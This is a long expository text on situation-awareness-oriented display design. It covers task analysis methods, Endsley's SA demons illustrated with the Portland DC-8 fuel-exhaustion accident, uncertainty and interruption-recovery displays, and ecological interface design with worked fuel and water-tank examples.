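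Researchers more often combine methods, as the ship-docking team did with HTA and GDTA. According to *Comparing, merging, and adapting methods of cognitive task analysis* (Hoffman, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), the main reason researchers give is that each method has different strengths in informing design.

Adams, Cooper and colleagues (2007), in *Camera-Equipped Mini UAVs for Wilderness Search Support*, combined GDTA with part of a cognitive work analysis to plan how small drones could help find missing people. Working with a volunteer rescue team in Utah, they identified six main goals, from responding to the first call to debriefing. They used the GDTA to decide which tasks to give to a drone, and the cognitive work analysis to find out what information its operator would need. This is surprising, since GDTA mainly produces a list of information requirements. In field trials, they found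 that they still had to improve the video presentation and coordinate the drone with ground searchers.

Curtis Humphrey, who worked on that study, and Julie Adams then applied both methods to a harder case, the response to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents. Analysts had mostly used them on narrower, physical systems. In an emergency response, people and teams are parts of the system, and one person's output is another's input. Humphrey and Adams extended both methods to capture more of this information and to link it more clearly to design requirements. They found that each method made up for weaknesses in the other.

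They also added cognitive information flow analysis to combine the results. It traces how people and system functions produce, use and transform information, including which steps can happen in parallel and where information might get stuck. A GDTA for each role would list what a team leader needs to know, but this analysis also shows who has to supply it.

Humphrey (2009), in *Information abstraction visualization for human-robot interaction*, used the results to design displays for people working with robots. In user tests, a technique for selecting the most useful information at each moment reduced mental workload and improved situation awareness and performance. The tests are encouraging for the display but provide little evidence about the analyses behind it, because a designer using GDTA alone might have thought of the same technique.

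### Which method to use

GDTA is the natural starting point for a display that has to support a whole job. Dominguez and colleagues recommend it when a new system will affect many of the user's decisions, and estimate that a full analysis takes about a month. A team with less time can outline all the main goals, then work out the details only for those the new system will support.

The critical decision method relies on experts recalling incidents, and a system that doesn't exist yet has none. The method can still help if experts have dealt with similar problems using older equipment. With HTA, the analyst can ask the designers what would happen if each operation failed, and can stop the analysis before it specifies a particular device. For an existing system, accident records can supply both failure rates for an HTA and incidents for an interview.

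HTA suits work that follows procedures, especially where a missed or badly timed step could be dangerous. If two experienced people could follow the same procedure and get very different results, studying incidents is a better use of the analyst's time.

The choice of method often depends on access to experts. A task diagram takes an hour at most and can be made with anyone who does the job, expert or not. For the knowledge audit, Dominguez and colleagues advise interviewing at least three or four experts for one to two hours each. *A "Thin-Slicing" Approach to Understanding Cognitive Challenges in Complex Command and Control* describes a team that had three days at a command centre for military unmanned vehicles and used ACTA to structure the visit. Understanding such work thoroughly normally takes weeks or months, so a visit this short is better for finding the difficult parts of the job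 than for listing everything operators need to know.

The choice also depends on how the results will be used. ACTA suits courses that teach judgement. HTA can provide step-by-step instructions for beginners, though these need far more detail than an analysis for experienced staff. HTA is also the best choice for staffing because it shows which operations have to happen at the same time. Analysts have used it to set staffing levels in a nuclear control room and to identify 56 critical tasks for a workload assessment at a new nuclear power station.

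A team designing for situation awareness can start with a GDTA and ask the experts which decisions they find hardest. It can then use the critical decision method on those decisions, and save HTA for operations where a slip would have serious consequences.

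## Checking a design against the eight "SA demons"

A draft display can contain every item on the requirements list and still leave the operator unaware of a problem. To find out why, a design team can check a draft interface, or the logs of a system already in service, against each of Endsley's eight "SA demons" in turn. In a talk reported by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), Endsley explained to people in the offshore drilling industry how most of the demons work. The table lists examples of signs a reviewer might look for, and its last column gives the level of awareness most directly affected.

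| Demon | How it undermines awareness | Sign in a design or log | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional tunneling | The operator fixates on one problem or display and drops the rest | A long stretch of work on one fault with no checks on other goals | 1, then 2 and 3 |
| Requisite memory trap | The interface makes the operator remember things, and working memory fails | Handwritten notes on the console; operators reopening the same page | 1 and 2 |
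| Workload, fatigue and other stressors | The operator gathers less information and decides too early | Fewer sources checked before decisions at busy times or late in a shift | 1 |
| Data overload | Data changes faster than the operator can take it in | Screens that nobody could read in the time available | 1 |
| Misplaced salience | Bright, moving or loud features draw attention to minor matters | The most eye-catching item is rarely the most important | 1 |
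| Complexity creep | Added features make the system too complicated to understand | Many modes; functions that nobody uses | 2 and 3 |
| Errant mental models | The operator interprets correct data with the wrong model | Operators predict the system's next action wrongly | 2 and 3 |
| Out-of-the-loop syndrome | The operator watches automation passively and loses track of it | Slow detection of failures and slow takeovers | All three |

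### Tunneling and the Portland accident

The DC-8 that ran out of fuel near Portland in 1978 is a standard example of tunneling, although the crew did look at the fuel gauges. A corroded part in the right landing gear had come apart, so the gear dropped with a thump and the crew could not confirm that it had locked. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, they had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when they broke off the approach at 17:12. The aircraft burned about 220 pounds a minute with the gear down and the flaps partly extended, which gave them roughly an hour.

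The NTSB's accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), contains much of the cockpit conversation. At about 17:49 the first officer asked what the fuel showed, and the captain answered "Five", meaning 5,000 pounds. Fuel pump lights began to blink, as they should at that quantity, and the captain said this was about right. A minute or two later he asked for landing figures based on another 15 minutes in the air and 3,000 or 4,000 pounds of fuel left. The flight engineer objected that 15 minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain then had the engineer tell the airline that they would land with about 4,000 pounds.

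These plans were incompatible. Fifteen minutes at 220 pounds a minute uses 3,300 pounds, which would have left about 1,700. At that rate, the tanks would be empty about 23 minutes after the 17:49 reading, at 18:12. The first engine failed at 18:06 and the last by 18:13. Shortly before the first failure, the engineer had said they had "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain said "Okay" and went on to discuss what to do if the gear collapsed on landing. When the first officer announced that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why.

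So the crew had Level 1 SA of the fuel but lacked Levels 2 and 3. The FAA observes that nobody related the fuel remaining and the rate of use to the flying time they needed. The cockpit had gauges for both quantities, but the crew had to do the division themselves while busy with something else. The gauge for total fuel moved only in steps of 1,000 pounds. At that rate of use, it changed about once every four and a half minutes, so two quick glances in a row would often have shown the same number.

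With a display of minutes remaining, the crew would not have had to do the division themselves. But it might not have saved the aircraft, because the captain had already heard a spoken warning about the time and carried on. The NTSB also found that the other two crew members contributed to the accident, because they either did not fully grasp how critical the fuel was or failed to get their concern across. None of the eight demons covers a junior colleague who doesn't press a warning on a senior one. Airlines dealt with that problem mainly by training crews to work as a team.

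### Displays that hold pilots' attention

The tunneling at Portland began with a fault. In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, Wickens (2005) lists fault management as one of four conditions that produce tunneling, along with the location of a head-up display, compelling three-dimensional displays, and complacency about automation. A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in the pilot's forward view. The pilot can read it without looking down, but may attend to the symbols and miss what is behind them. In 1980 Fischer, Haines and Price found that pilots using a head-up display were more likely to miss an aircraft that had unexpectedly moved onto the runway, although they did not test the difference statistically.

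Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened. Pilots missed 36% of events outside the window when they had a head-up display and 27% when they didn't. There was no reliable difference for events inside the cockpit or for the first surprise of an experiment, though pilots missed fewer first surprises with the display (37%) than without it (48%). Wickens and colleagues suspect this reversal occurred because several of the studies without a head-up display used another absorbing display, a "highway in the sky" that draws the route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues found that highway displays, text links with controllers and graphical route displays also hindered detection.

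An experiment by Iani and Wickens, reported in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), contradicts this. Forty pilots flew three simulated approaches, half of the pilots using a tunnel display and the other half using written heading and altitude commands. On the last approach, a storm changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilot had to choose between two paths. Afterwards, 60% of the pilots with the tunnel reported noticing the change, compared with 20% of the others. The tunnel group also flew more accurately, straying an average of 15 metres from the path, compared with 203 metres for the other group.

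The most likely explanation is that the tunnel made flying easier and left the pilots with attention to spare. The storm also appeared on a map in the corner of the same screen, whereas in the studies that found worse detection, the missed event was often outside the window. An engaging display may therefore help people notice what is on or next to it but make them miss things elsewhere. A reviewer can't tell whether a display will cause tunneling just by looking at it, and needs to stage an unexpected event away from the display while people are using it.

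A louder alarm may not remedy tunneling, because operators whose attention is fixed elsewhere can miss it just as they miss the gauges. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, describe simulator experiments in which operators at odds with an automated system gave nearly all their attention to resolving the conflict and neglected both visual and auditory alarms.

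### The requisite memory trap

An interface creates a "requisite memory trap" when it requires the operator to remember information. Everyone forgets things, but the designer is responsible for that requirement. It arises when two values that belong together are on separate screens, when a message disappears after a few seconds, or when a display shows the present state but not what has changed.

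The storm experiment is a good example of the last of these. The storm moved so slowly, on a map that was itself rotating, that nobody could have seen it turn. To detect the change, a pilot had to remember the storm's earlier heading and compare it with the current one. Iani and Wickens found that none of the ten pilots who had neither the tunnel nor a spoken warning from a controller noticed the change. With a spoken warning, four out of ten did. A line showing the storm's recent track would have let pilots see the change without relying on memory.

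Interruptions make the trap worse. A naval operator watching aircraft on a map has to notice when one turns inbound, speeds up or switches on its fire-control radar. After a minute's interruption, the operator has to compare the map with a memory of how it looked before, and people routinely miss changes in laboratory versions of this task. A list of what changed during the interruption can help, but only if it is quicker to read than the map.

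A reviewer can look for memory traps in a draft by taking each decision in the GDTA and marking where its requirements appear. A decision whose requirements are split between screens is a likely trap. Interrupting people halfway through a task and asking them to resume shows whether the split causes problems in practice.

### Workload, fatigue and other stressors

Stress narrows attention towards the centre of a person's gaze, so they miss events at the edges. In the talk that SPE reported, Endsley used the term "premature closure" to describe how people under stress gather a few pieces of information in no particular order and then decide without collecting the rest. A review can easily overlook this mistake, because the interface contained the missing information and the same operator would have found it under less stress.

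Operators can also miss more events when they have less work. In the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 20% of unexpected events while taxiing, 39% on approach and 47% in cruise, which is usually the quietest part of a flight. The researchers suggest that pilots are more vigilant near an airport because they expect traffic there. The figures for different phases came from different studies, so other factors may have varied too. Even so, a design team that tested only the busiest moments would miss problems that arise when operators aren't expecting anything.

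Endsley's remedy for stress is to practise responses until they become habits, as people do in fire drills, because habits place little demand on working memory. Designers can do less than trainers, but they can keep urgent controls in the same place in every situation and avoid asking operators for optional information when they are busiest. Otherwise, this demon mostly affects testing, which should include tired people, long shifts and several problems at once.

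### Complexity creep and errant mental models

Complexity creep in a system often produces an errant mental model in the person using it. As Endsley told the drilling industry, buyers choose the system with 15 features over the one with 12, then use a small part of it and misunderstand how that part works.

Modes, the system states that determine what controls and displays do, are a common source of trouble. In a mode error, the operator acts as if the system were in a different mode. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was trying to sort out a faulty landing-gear light at night near Miami. Wickens and colleagues mention that somebody then unintentionally decoupled the autopilot and that nobody noticed a low-altitude alert. The crew carried on as though the autopilot were still holding their height, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. The FAA puts the death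 toll at 101.

Those pilots may have understood the autopilot well in general, but they didn't know its mode had changed, so they kept using a mental model that was correct for a different mode. A clearer indication of the current mode addresses that problem. It doesn't help a pilot who reads the mode correctly but misunderstands what it does. In that case, the designer has to simplify the mode's behaviour or show what the system will do next.

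The Portland crew seem to have had a false idea of this second kind. As the engines failed, the engineer reported that a gauge was showing zero, and the captain replied, "You got a thousand pounds. You got to." The FAA concludes that the crew wrongly assumed there was still fuel when the gauges read zero or nearly zero. Certification rules required the gauges to read zero once all the *usable* fuel had gone, so there was no hidden reserve. Seven months earlier, the airline had fitted new gauges that required pilots to multiply the reading for each tank by 100 and the reading for the total by 1,000. The conversation doesn't prove that this confused anyone, but a review for complexity creep should pick up two scales for the same quantity.

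Errant mental models are hard to find by inspecting an interface because they are in operators' heads. The reviewer can pause a simulation, ask operators what the system will do next and why, then resume it to check their predictions. An operator who predicts wrongly but confidently has an errant model. If several make the same wrong prediction, the design probably encourages it.

### How often each kind of error occurs

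The usual figures come from two counts. In Endsley's study of airline accidents, 72% of the 32 errors were in perception, 22% in comprehension and 6% in projection. SA Technologies dates the accidents to 1989–1992. In 1996 Jones and Endsley applied a similar classification to reports that aviation staff had sent voluntarily to NASA's incident database, and attributed about 76% of the errors to perception, 20% to comprehension and 3% to projection.

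The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Endsley took part in both studies, and both classified events from written accounts using similar categories. Even if the 32 airline errors were a random sample, the true share of projection errors could plausibly be between about 2% and 20%.

Accident reports cover only events that ended badly. Voluntary reports cover only what somebody noticed and chose to write down, so an error that the crew never discovered won't appear unless somebody else saw it. Neither sample includes the occasions when people noticed a problem in time, and without those nobody can calculate how often people miss things. Wickens and colleagues originally meant to include accident reports in their analysis but gave up because the pilots had eventually detected the event in nearly every relevant case, and the reports rarely showed when. Simulator studies record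 every opportunity to notice a problem, but the experimenters chose the events.

Coding is another weak point, as Portland shows. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure "to monitor properly the aircraft's fuel state", which sounds like a failure of perception, but anyone who reads the conversation would be more likely to call it a failure of comprehension or projection. If many reports are like this one, some of the 72% belongs in the other two groups.

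The proportions also vary between fields. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* applies Endsley's classification to 200 incident reports from hospitals. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, a review of displays for anaesthetists, attributes 42% of the errors in anaesthesia to perception, which is still the largest share but far below the figure for aviation. Patient monitors may make the basic facts easier to perceive, or the coders may have classified errors differently. A team designing for another field shouldn't assume the aviation percentages apply.

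People borrow such figures anyway. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* states that numerous studies have confirmed that 88% of human-related causes of accidents in high-risk settings are attributable to situation awareness. This applies the airline figure too broadly, much as Endsley's slides did.

In a newer count, described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware*, FAA researchers examined 155 reports about helicopter air ambulances from 2013 to 2023, two-thirds of them voluntary, and found situation awareness cited more often than any other human factor. That is a good reason to look for awareness problems in air ambulances, but a designer also needs to know which information the pilot lacked and why.

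### Whether the list works as a checklist

The list is untidy as a theory of error because it mixes different kinds of problem. Misplaced salience and complexity creep are faults in a system. Fatigue is a condition of the operator and may be caused by the shift pattern. Tunneling and out-of-the-loop syndrome happen to people, sometimes because of other items on the list. A team that writes "tunneling" in its review still has to find the cause, while a finding such as "the least important light is the brightest" already suggests a fix.

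The demons also overlap. The Portland crew fixated on the gear, worked under stress, and believed they had fuel when the gauges read zero, so three demons fit that accident. The Everglades crew made a mode error because they were tunneling on a light. Two reviewers could agree on what happened in either cockpit and still mark different demons.

The error counts also don't show which demons matter most, because Endsley sorts perception errors by whether the data was unavailable, hard to detect, not monitored, misperceived or forgotten. Forgotten data corresponds roughly to the memory trap. Failure to monitor available data, the largest category at 30% of all awareness errors, could result from tunneling, overload, misplaced salience or automation. No demon corresponds to unavailable data, although a GDTA should identify the missing data.

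Endsley's list mixes causes with symptoms, so a reviewer may find the same fault under two headings. That is defensible in a checklist, because a duplicate finding wastes a few minutes, while a missing heading could do much more harm. A symptom such as a slow takeover may also be the first thing a reviewer notices in a log. This defence is persuasive as long as the team doesn't stop at the label. For each finding, it should record the design feature, the SA requirement that the operator failed to get, and what the reviewer saw. For Portland, the entry might be "fuel shown in pounds; time remaining not shown; crew planned 15 more minutes without calculating what would be left".

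There seems to be no published test of whether the list finds anything that an ordinary usability review would miss. There is certainly some overlap, because Jakob Nielsen's widely used usability heuristics already include letting people recognise information instead of recalling it, which covers much of the memory trap. The list is more likely to add something on tunneling, stress and automation, because these appear only when someone pursues several goals over a long period, and many usability reviews cover one task at a time.

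In a simple test, two groups of reviewers could examine the same interface, one using the demons and the other standard heuristics. Researchers could then watch operators use the interface in a simulator and count how many of their errors each group had predicted. False alarms would also be worth counting, since a list this broad could lead reviewers to find a demon in almost any design.

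## Turning requirements into displays without overloading the operator

A goal-directed task analysis can produce more than a hundred SA requirements, too many to show at once with equal emphasis. SAOD therefore includes general principles for deciding what to combine, emphasise or keep in the background. Endsley's slides list six, and the textbook by Endsley, Bolté and Jones adds two more, on using several senses and on filtering.

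### The general principles

Organising a display around goals means grouping the information needed for each decision, even if it comes from different equipment. A crew deciding whether to divert needs fuel, weather and runway information, which a conventional cockpit may show in three places because three systems produce it. Goals change, so Endsley also wants the arrangement to be flexible. But people find information faster when it stays in the same place. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator switch between a few fixed layouts, one for each main goal.

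Showing Level 2 information directly means the operator does not have to calculate or remember as much. For example, an engineer who reads "3 bar below the limit" instead of "97 bar" does not have to remember the limit.

Projection takes more mental effort, and Endsley notes that novices find it difficult. Oury and Ritter (2021), in *How User-Centered Design Supports Situation Awareness for Complex Interfaces*, suggest a simple aid, a trend line showing how a value has changed over time, but advise designers to fix problems with perception and comprehension first. This order is sensible because operators cannot project from a reading they missed. Oury and Ritter also warn that people may project a current trend too far. For example, a straight line drawn ahead of a storm would encourage this mistake if the storm was about to turn.

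The operator also needs a constant overview of all the main goals, including those nobody is working on. Endsley calls this global SA. A strip with one indicator for each goal might be enough, as long as no window can cover it. When the operator opens a detailed view beside the overview, Oury and Ritter suggest showing less detail in the overview and making new changes stand out more.

An overview helps only if the operator looks at it, and people absorbed in a problem often don't. Endsley therefore asks designers to balance goal-driven and data-driven processing. The display should make the current goal easy to pursue but still interrupt the operator when something serious changes elsewhere. These aims compete for the operator's attention, and no general rule sets the right balance. A designer can at least list the events that should make an operator change goals, and reserve the strongest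 signals, including alarms, for those events.

Experienced operators often recognise a type of situation from a few cues, which bring to mind a schema, their stored pattern for that type of situation. Endsley wants displays to make the cues for important schemas prominent. For a pilot, visible moisture and an air temperature near freezing together suggest icing, so a display could highlight the combination. The critical decision method can help designers find such cues.

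When an operator's eyes are busy, designers can present some information through another sense. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes how Watson and Sanderson turned data from anaesthesia into a continuous background sound, so that users could hear significant changes while doing other tasks. For visual signals, Oury and Ritter recommend at least two codes, such as colour and text, because about 8% of Western men have some form of red–green colour blindness.

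The textbook also warns designers about filtering, because software may hide information that the operator will soon need. If a hidden item reappears later, the operator has missed its history and has little basis for predicting what it will do next. Dimming an item is often safer than hiding it. In one air-defence study reported by St. John and Smallman, software used fairly simple rules to rate the threat from each aircraft and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones. Operators could easily see the dangerous aircraft, and their performance improved substantially.

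### From fuel requirement to fuel display

Suppose an aircraft is holding, or circling, near its destination at 14:00 with 6,000 kg of fuel. It burns 2,400 kg an hour, needs 1,600 kg to reach its alternate airport and must keep 1,200 kg in reserve. The crew has to decide how long the aircraft can hold before diverting.

Those four figures are the Level 1 requirements. At Level 2, the crew needs to know how much fuel is available for holding, and at Level 3, how long it will last:

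- 6,000 − 1,600 − 1,200 = 3,200 kg
- 3,200 ÷ 2,400 = 1⅓ hours, or 80 minutes

A gauge showing 6,000 kg gives only one of the four figures. It may also look reassuring, because 6,000 kg is enough for two and a half hours of flying at this rate. A better display would show the 80 minutes as a bar that shrinks to nothing by the time the crew has to leave, with that time, 15:20, beside it.

Now suppose the display assumes a burn rate of 2,400 kg an hour, but the aircraft is burning 3,000 kg, perhaps because its landing gear is down, as it was at Portland. The crew can hold for only 64 minutes. The table shows what the crew would see after half an hour if the display uses the correct fuel quantity but divides it by the wrong rate.

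| | 14:00 | 14:30, if the rate is 2,400 kg/h | 14:30, if the rate is 3,000 kg/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gauge | 6,000 kg | 4,800 kg | 4,500 kg |
| Holding time displayed | 80 min | 50 min | 43 min |
| Departure time displayed | 15:20 | 15:20 | 15:12 |
| Actual holding time left | 80 or 64 min | 50 min | 34 min |

The bar hides the error because the crew expects the bar to shrink. Few people would notice that the bar had lost about 37 minutes in half an hour. The error is easier to see in the departure time, which should stay the same but has moved eight minutes earlier. The new time is still about eight minutes too late. The flight to the alternate may also use more fuel than planned. If it uses 25% more, it needs 2,000 kg, and the crew could hold for only 56 minutes from the start.

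Going back to the plain gauge would make the crew do the arithmetic again. A better display would keep the bar, show the burn rate beside it and indicate whether that rate is measured or assumed. Measuring the fuel flowing to the engines would correct the error in this example but would not detect a leak from a tank.

### Showing what is uncertain

The operator needs to know how far to trust information, so the analysis can include uncertainty as a requirement. In a GDTA for military imagery analysts, Endsley lists "confidence in information" as a requirement, with weather conditions and reports of recent activity among the data that support it. The textbook has six principles for displaying such uncertainty:

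- Identify missing information explicitly. An empty area on a map could mean that there are no aircraft or that the radar doesn't cover it.
- Help the operator judge how reliable each sensor is, for example by showing when conditions are outside its normal range.
- Make more certain data more prominent, perhaps with solid lines for confirmed positions and faint ones for estimates.
- Show how old the information is.
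- Show how much confidence the operator can place in a result that combines several sources, such as the 80 minutes of holding time.
- Support what people do to reduce uncertainty, such as checking a second source.

Designers need to be careful with the principle that more certain data should be more prominent. An unidentified aircraft that might be hostile deserves more attention than a confirmed airliner, so a faint symbol would be a poor choice for it. The designer has to show an item's importance separately from its certainty, perhaps using colour for one and outline for the other.

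Showing uncertainty everywhere would also add clutter. In the fuel example, a burn rate between 2,400 and 3,000 kg an hour gives a holding time of 64 to 80 minutes. If the crew expect the storm to clear in 20 minutes, the range hardly matters. If they expect to wait 70 minutes, the range could change their decision, and a single figure would hide the risk that they can't hold that long.

### The redesigned maintenance control centre

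The textbook illustrates the general principles by redesigning the displays of a maintenance control centre (MCC). Its operators monitor equipment at many sites and repair faults remotely or send technicians. The original main screen listed the sites by code and name, coloured by alarm status. To find out what was wrong, an operator opened a window for the site, then another for the affected system and its components.

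The colours made alarms easy to notice, but the design organised information by hardware location rather than by the operator's goals. Operators had to remember what they had seen in earlier windows and could miss one fault while tracing another. A red site did not show whether the fault was affecting anyone.

The GDTA showed that operators mainly needed to know how an outage affected operations, how long it would last and where to send staff. The new main screen therefore lists alarms in order of priority. Beside each fault, it shows the effect on operations and customers and the estimated time until the system returns to service. Operators can tell at once whether a fault has only removed a backup or is disrupting many users. A map provides an overview and helps operators assign technicians, and a second screen shows the details of the selected fault.

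The book offers this example to illustrate the principles, so it is not evidence that operators performed better. The real centres also had problems that a new screen could not solve. *Situation Awareness in Airway Facilities* (Truitt and Ahlstrom, 2000) describes 42 centres in the United States that looked after air traffic control equipment, and the book's centre appears to be of this kind. Studies at four sites found that specialists spent only 7–11% of their time looking at monitors showing the system's current state. This may be an underestimate, because the observers couldn't record how specialists divided their attention between tasks.

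Another team found that specialists at six of the 21 centres it visited did not use the remote system for primary monitoring and learned of outages by telephone. The team attributed this partly to poor training, unclear responsibility for monitoring and doubts about the system's accuracy. Operators who distrust the data have little reason to consult a list of alarms, even if it is well ordered.

### Why data overload is a problem of meaning

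Operators using the original MCC screens could see that a site had a fault but not whether it mattered. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth argue that this kind of difficulty, understanding data in context, is the root of data overload. People often describe overload instead as clutter (too many items on a screen) or a workload bottleneck (too much to do in the time available). Context matters because an item's meaning depends on how it relates to other data and to a person's interests and expectations. For example, a fuel reading of 4,500 kg is unremarkable by itself but is a warning sign to a crew that expected 4,800 kg.

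They therefore expect the usual remedies to fail. A filter uses fixed criteria for importance, so it may remove the item that would have helped the operator understand the others. Summarising makes the display tidier but can remove the details that show how two events are connected. Automated selection requires software to determine what matters in the current context, which is the original problem. If the software gets this wrong, the operator may never learn that anything is missing.

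The 2002 paper's objection to automated selection is now its most dated argument, because current language models can take far more context into account than the software of that time. But they can use only the context they receive, and the operator still needs a way to notice a bad selection.

Woods and colleagues propose that organisation should come before selectivity. The designer arranges the data to show the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in the field, and people then direct their own attention to what is relevant. In the fuel example, the display could be a graph of planned and actual fuel over time. After half an hour, the actual line would be 300 kg below the plan, and its steeper slope would show that fuel was burning faster than planned, which the shrinking bar did not show.

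Endsley and Woods and colleagues agree that the designer should show how data fit together and be wary of filters, but they disagree about how much a designer can work out in advance. Endsley's approach is to find out what information each decision requires and display it, which works well when the analysts have anticipated the decision. Woods and colleagues are more concerned with situations in which nobody knows beforehand which data will be informative. An overview of all the goals helps in such situations, but it contains only what the analysts thought to include.

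Woods and colleagues offer constraints that any solution must meet, not a finished design. Displays of relationships also have a drawback, because a busy crew can read "leave by 15:20" much faster than it can interpret a graph. For fuel, it makes sense to show the time prominently, with the graph beside it. Ecological interface design goes further towards displaying relationships, which it derives from the constraints of the system itself.

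### Catching up after an interruption

Operators who return from an interruption may not see at once what has changed, though designers often assume they will. St. John and Smallman report that in laboratory versions of the naval task of watching aircraft on a map, people without any aid missed up to 48% of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. Even when monitoring in real time, they missed 30%. People also overestimated their ability to notice changes, so asking operators whether they need help may not reveal the problem.

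St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, remembering the task afterwards, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. They concentrate on detection because designers have neglected it. An unaided operator has to remember the earlier scene and match each symbol to its aircraft. This matching may be almost impossible if many similar symbols have moved.

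Their remedy is to have software detect the changes, notify the operator unobtrusively, summarise the changes so that the operator can prioritise them, and provide details on demand. They built CHEX ("Change History EXplicit") to do this. It lists changes in a table at the edge of the workspace, with each aircraft's number, the time and a brief description. The operator can sort the table by any of these attributes. Selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other changes in the table.

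Some solutions that were more obvious than CHEX worked worse. Red circles around every changed aircraft cluttered the map without showing which change came first or mattered most, and people took 29% longer to find critical changes with them than with CHEX. An instant replay was worse than no tool. People still had to spot the changes themselves, at high speed, and they weren't monitoring the current situation while they watched.

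CHEX did not work best for every task. When people supervised a mission and received reports from team members, a version that showed new messages directly on the map worked better than one that required a click. The map version limited clutter by hiding older messages. St. John and Smallman suggest that extra clutter may be worth accepting just after an interruption, when catching up is the main task, but not during ordinary monitoring.

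The tool's designers tested it themselves. Its usefulness elsewhere depends on how well software can recognise a significant change, for which they propose simple rules, or "trip wires", based on a task analysis. A change that no rule covers won't appear in the table, and an operator who relies on the table may not look for it on the map.

### Current practice in one control room

*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) turns many of the same ideas into numbered requirements for developers. The guide is for Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory where control-room operators keep the particle beams running safely. These operators take priority, so physicists and engineers get separate views or settings, and any shared display must open in the operators' version.

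Developers must combine raw data into summary indicators wherever possible, such as "open" or "closed" for a safety interlock, but always provide a way to see the underlying data. Critical conditions must be visible on every relevant page. Displays must also help operators anticipate problems, for example by showing a rising temperature before it triggers an automatic shutdown. When an operator changes tasks, the interface must keep or redisplay details such as the time and the machine's mode. This would help someone resume an interrupted task, but unlike CHEX, it doesn't list what has changed.

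Hill and colleagues cite Endsley's three levels but organise their guidance around monitoring, detection and selection, where selection means choosing and taking an action. Endsley keeps awareness separate from action, and combining them causes some confusion. For example, the guide treats "Will the beam remain stable?" as a selection question, although answering it requires a projection. A developer who took the example literally might provide a better control when the operator needed a forecast.

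Some of the requirements also conflict. Developers must hide secondary details until the user asks for them, but common tasks should ideally take no more than three interactions. Hiding more makes the first screen clearer but may add steps to a diagnosis. Hill and colleagues accept that designs for novices and experts involve trade-offs, and require teams to test how well an interface supports perception, comprehension and projection in normal and abnormal conditions.

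## Deciding between SA-oriented and ecological interface design

Suppose an aircraft's tanks lose 1,500 kg of fuel in half an hour, but the flow meters show that the engines burned only 1,200 kg. The other 300 kg has probably leaked. A display that compared the two figures would reveal the leak even if no pilot had mentioned leaks in the designers' interviews.

Ecological interface design (EID) builds displays from relationships that hold as long as the system is intact. *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) set out the theory. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people steer by seeing what their surroundings allow. A driver, for example, sees a "field of safe travel" ahead of the car. According to *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018), interfaces in settings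 such as nuclear control rooms typically contained all the necessary data, but operators could not see in them what the process would and wouldn't allow. EID was an attempt to display those possibilities and limits.

### Describing the system instead of the job

EID starts with work domain analysis, which describes the system people control independently of the tasks they are doing. The analyst arranges this description in an abstraction hierarchy, from the system's purpose down to its physical form. The table shows an abstraction hierarchy for a heated water tank, which is similar to but much simpler than DURESS, the simulated process that accompanied the original theory.

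| Level | Heated water tank |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supply a building with enough water at 40°C |
| Abstract function | Conservation of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | Supplying, storing and heating water |
| Physical function | What the valves, tank and heater can do, such as the heater's maximum power |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like |

Operators can move up a level to see why something is there, or down a level to see how it works. If the water is too cool, they can start from the purpose, check whether the energy balance is wrong, and then look for the part responsible.

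The second component of EID is Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is automatic, such as turning a tap while watching the flow. Rule-based behaviour is applying a known response to a familiar sign, such as opening the inlet valve when the level is low. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, which people need when no rule fits. Vicente and Rasmussen want an interface to support all three without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. The designer uses the hierarchy to determine what the display contains and the three kinds of behaviour to guide how to draw it.

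### A water tank with an unforeseen fault

Suppose the tank supplies 2 kg of water a second. Cold water enters at 15°C, one controller adjusts the inlet valve to keep the level constant, and another adjusts the heater to keep the water at 40°C. Heating 1 kg of water by one degree takes 4.2 kJ, so the heater needs 2 × 4.2 × 25 = 210 kW, ignoring small losses. Two balances must hold, with heat measured relative to the incoming water:

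- **Mass:** inflow = outflow + the rate at which the tank gains water
- **Energy:** heater power = heat leaving in the outflow + the rate at which the tank gains heat

The designer draws each balance as two horizontal bars, one above the other, and joins their ends. The upper bar shows the left side of the equation and the lower bar the right side. If the balance holds, the outline is a rectangle. It stays a rectangle while the tank fills, because the lower bar includes the water going into storage. If water or heat goes missing, the lower bar is too short and one side of the outline slants.

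Now the tank starts to leak 0.3 kg a second. The controllers let in more water and turn up the heater, so the level, temperature and outflow all look normal. But the inflow is now 2.3 kg a second and the heater uses 2.3 × 4.2 × 25 = 241.5 kW, so both outlines slant. The table compares this leak with two other faults.

| Condition | Mass bars (kg/s) | Energy bars (kW) | What slants |
|---|---|---|---|
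| Normal | 2.0 and 2.0 | 210 and 210 | Nothing |
| Leak | 2.3 and 2.0 | 241.5 and 210 | Both outlines |
| Wet insulation loses 20 kW | 2.0 and 2.0 | 230 and 210 | Energy only |
| Inflow meter reads 15% too high | 2.3 and 2.0 | 210 and 210 | Mass only |

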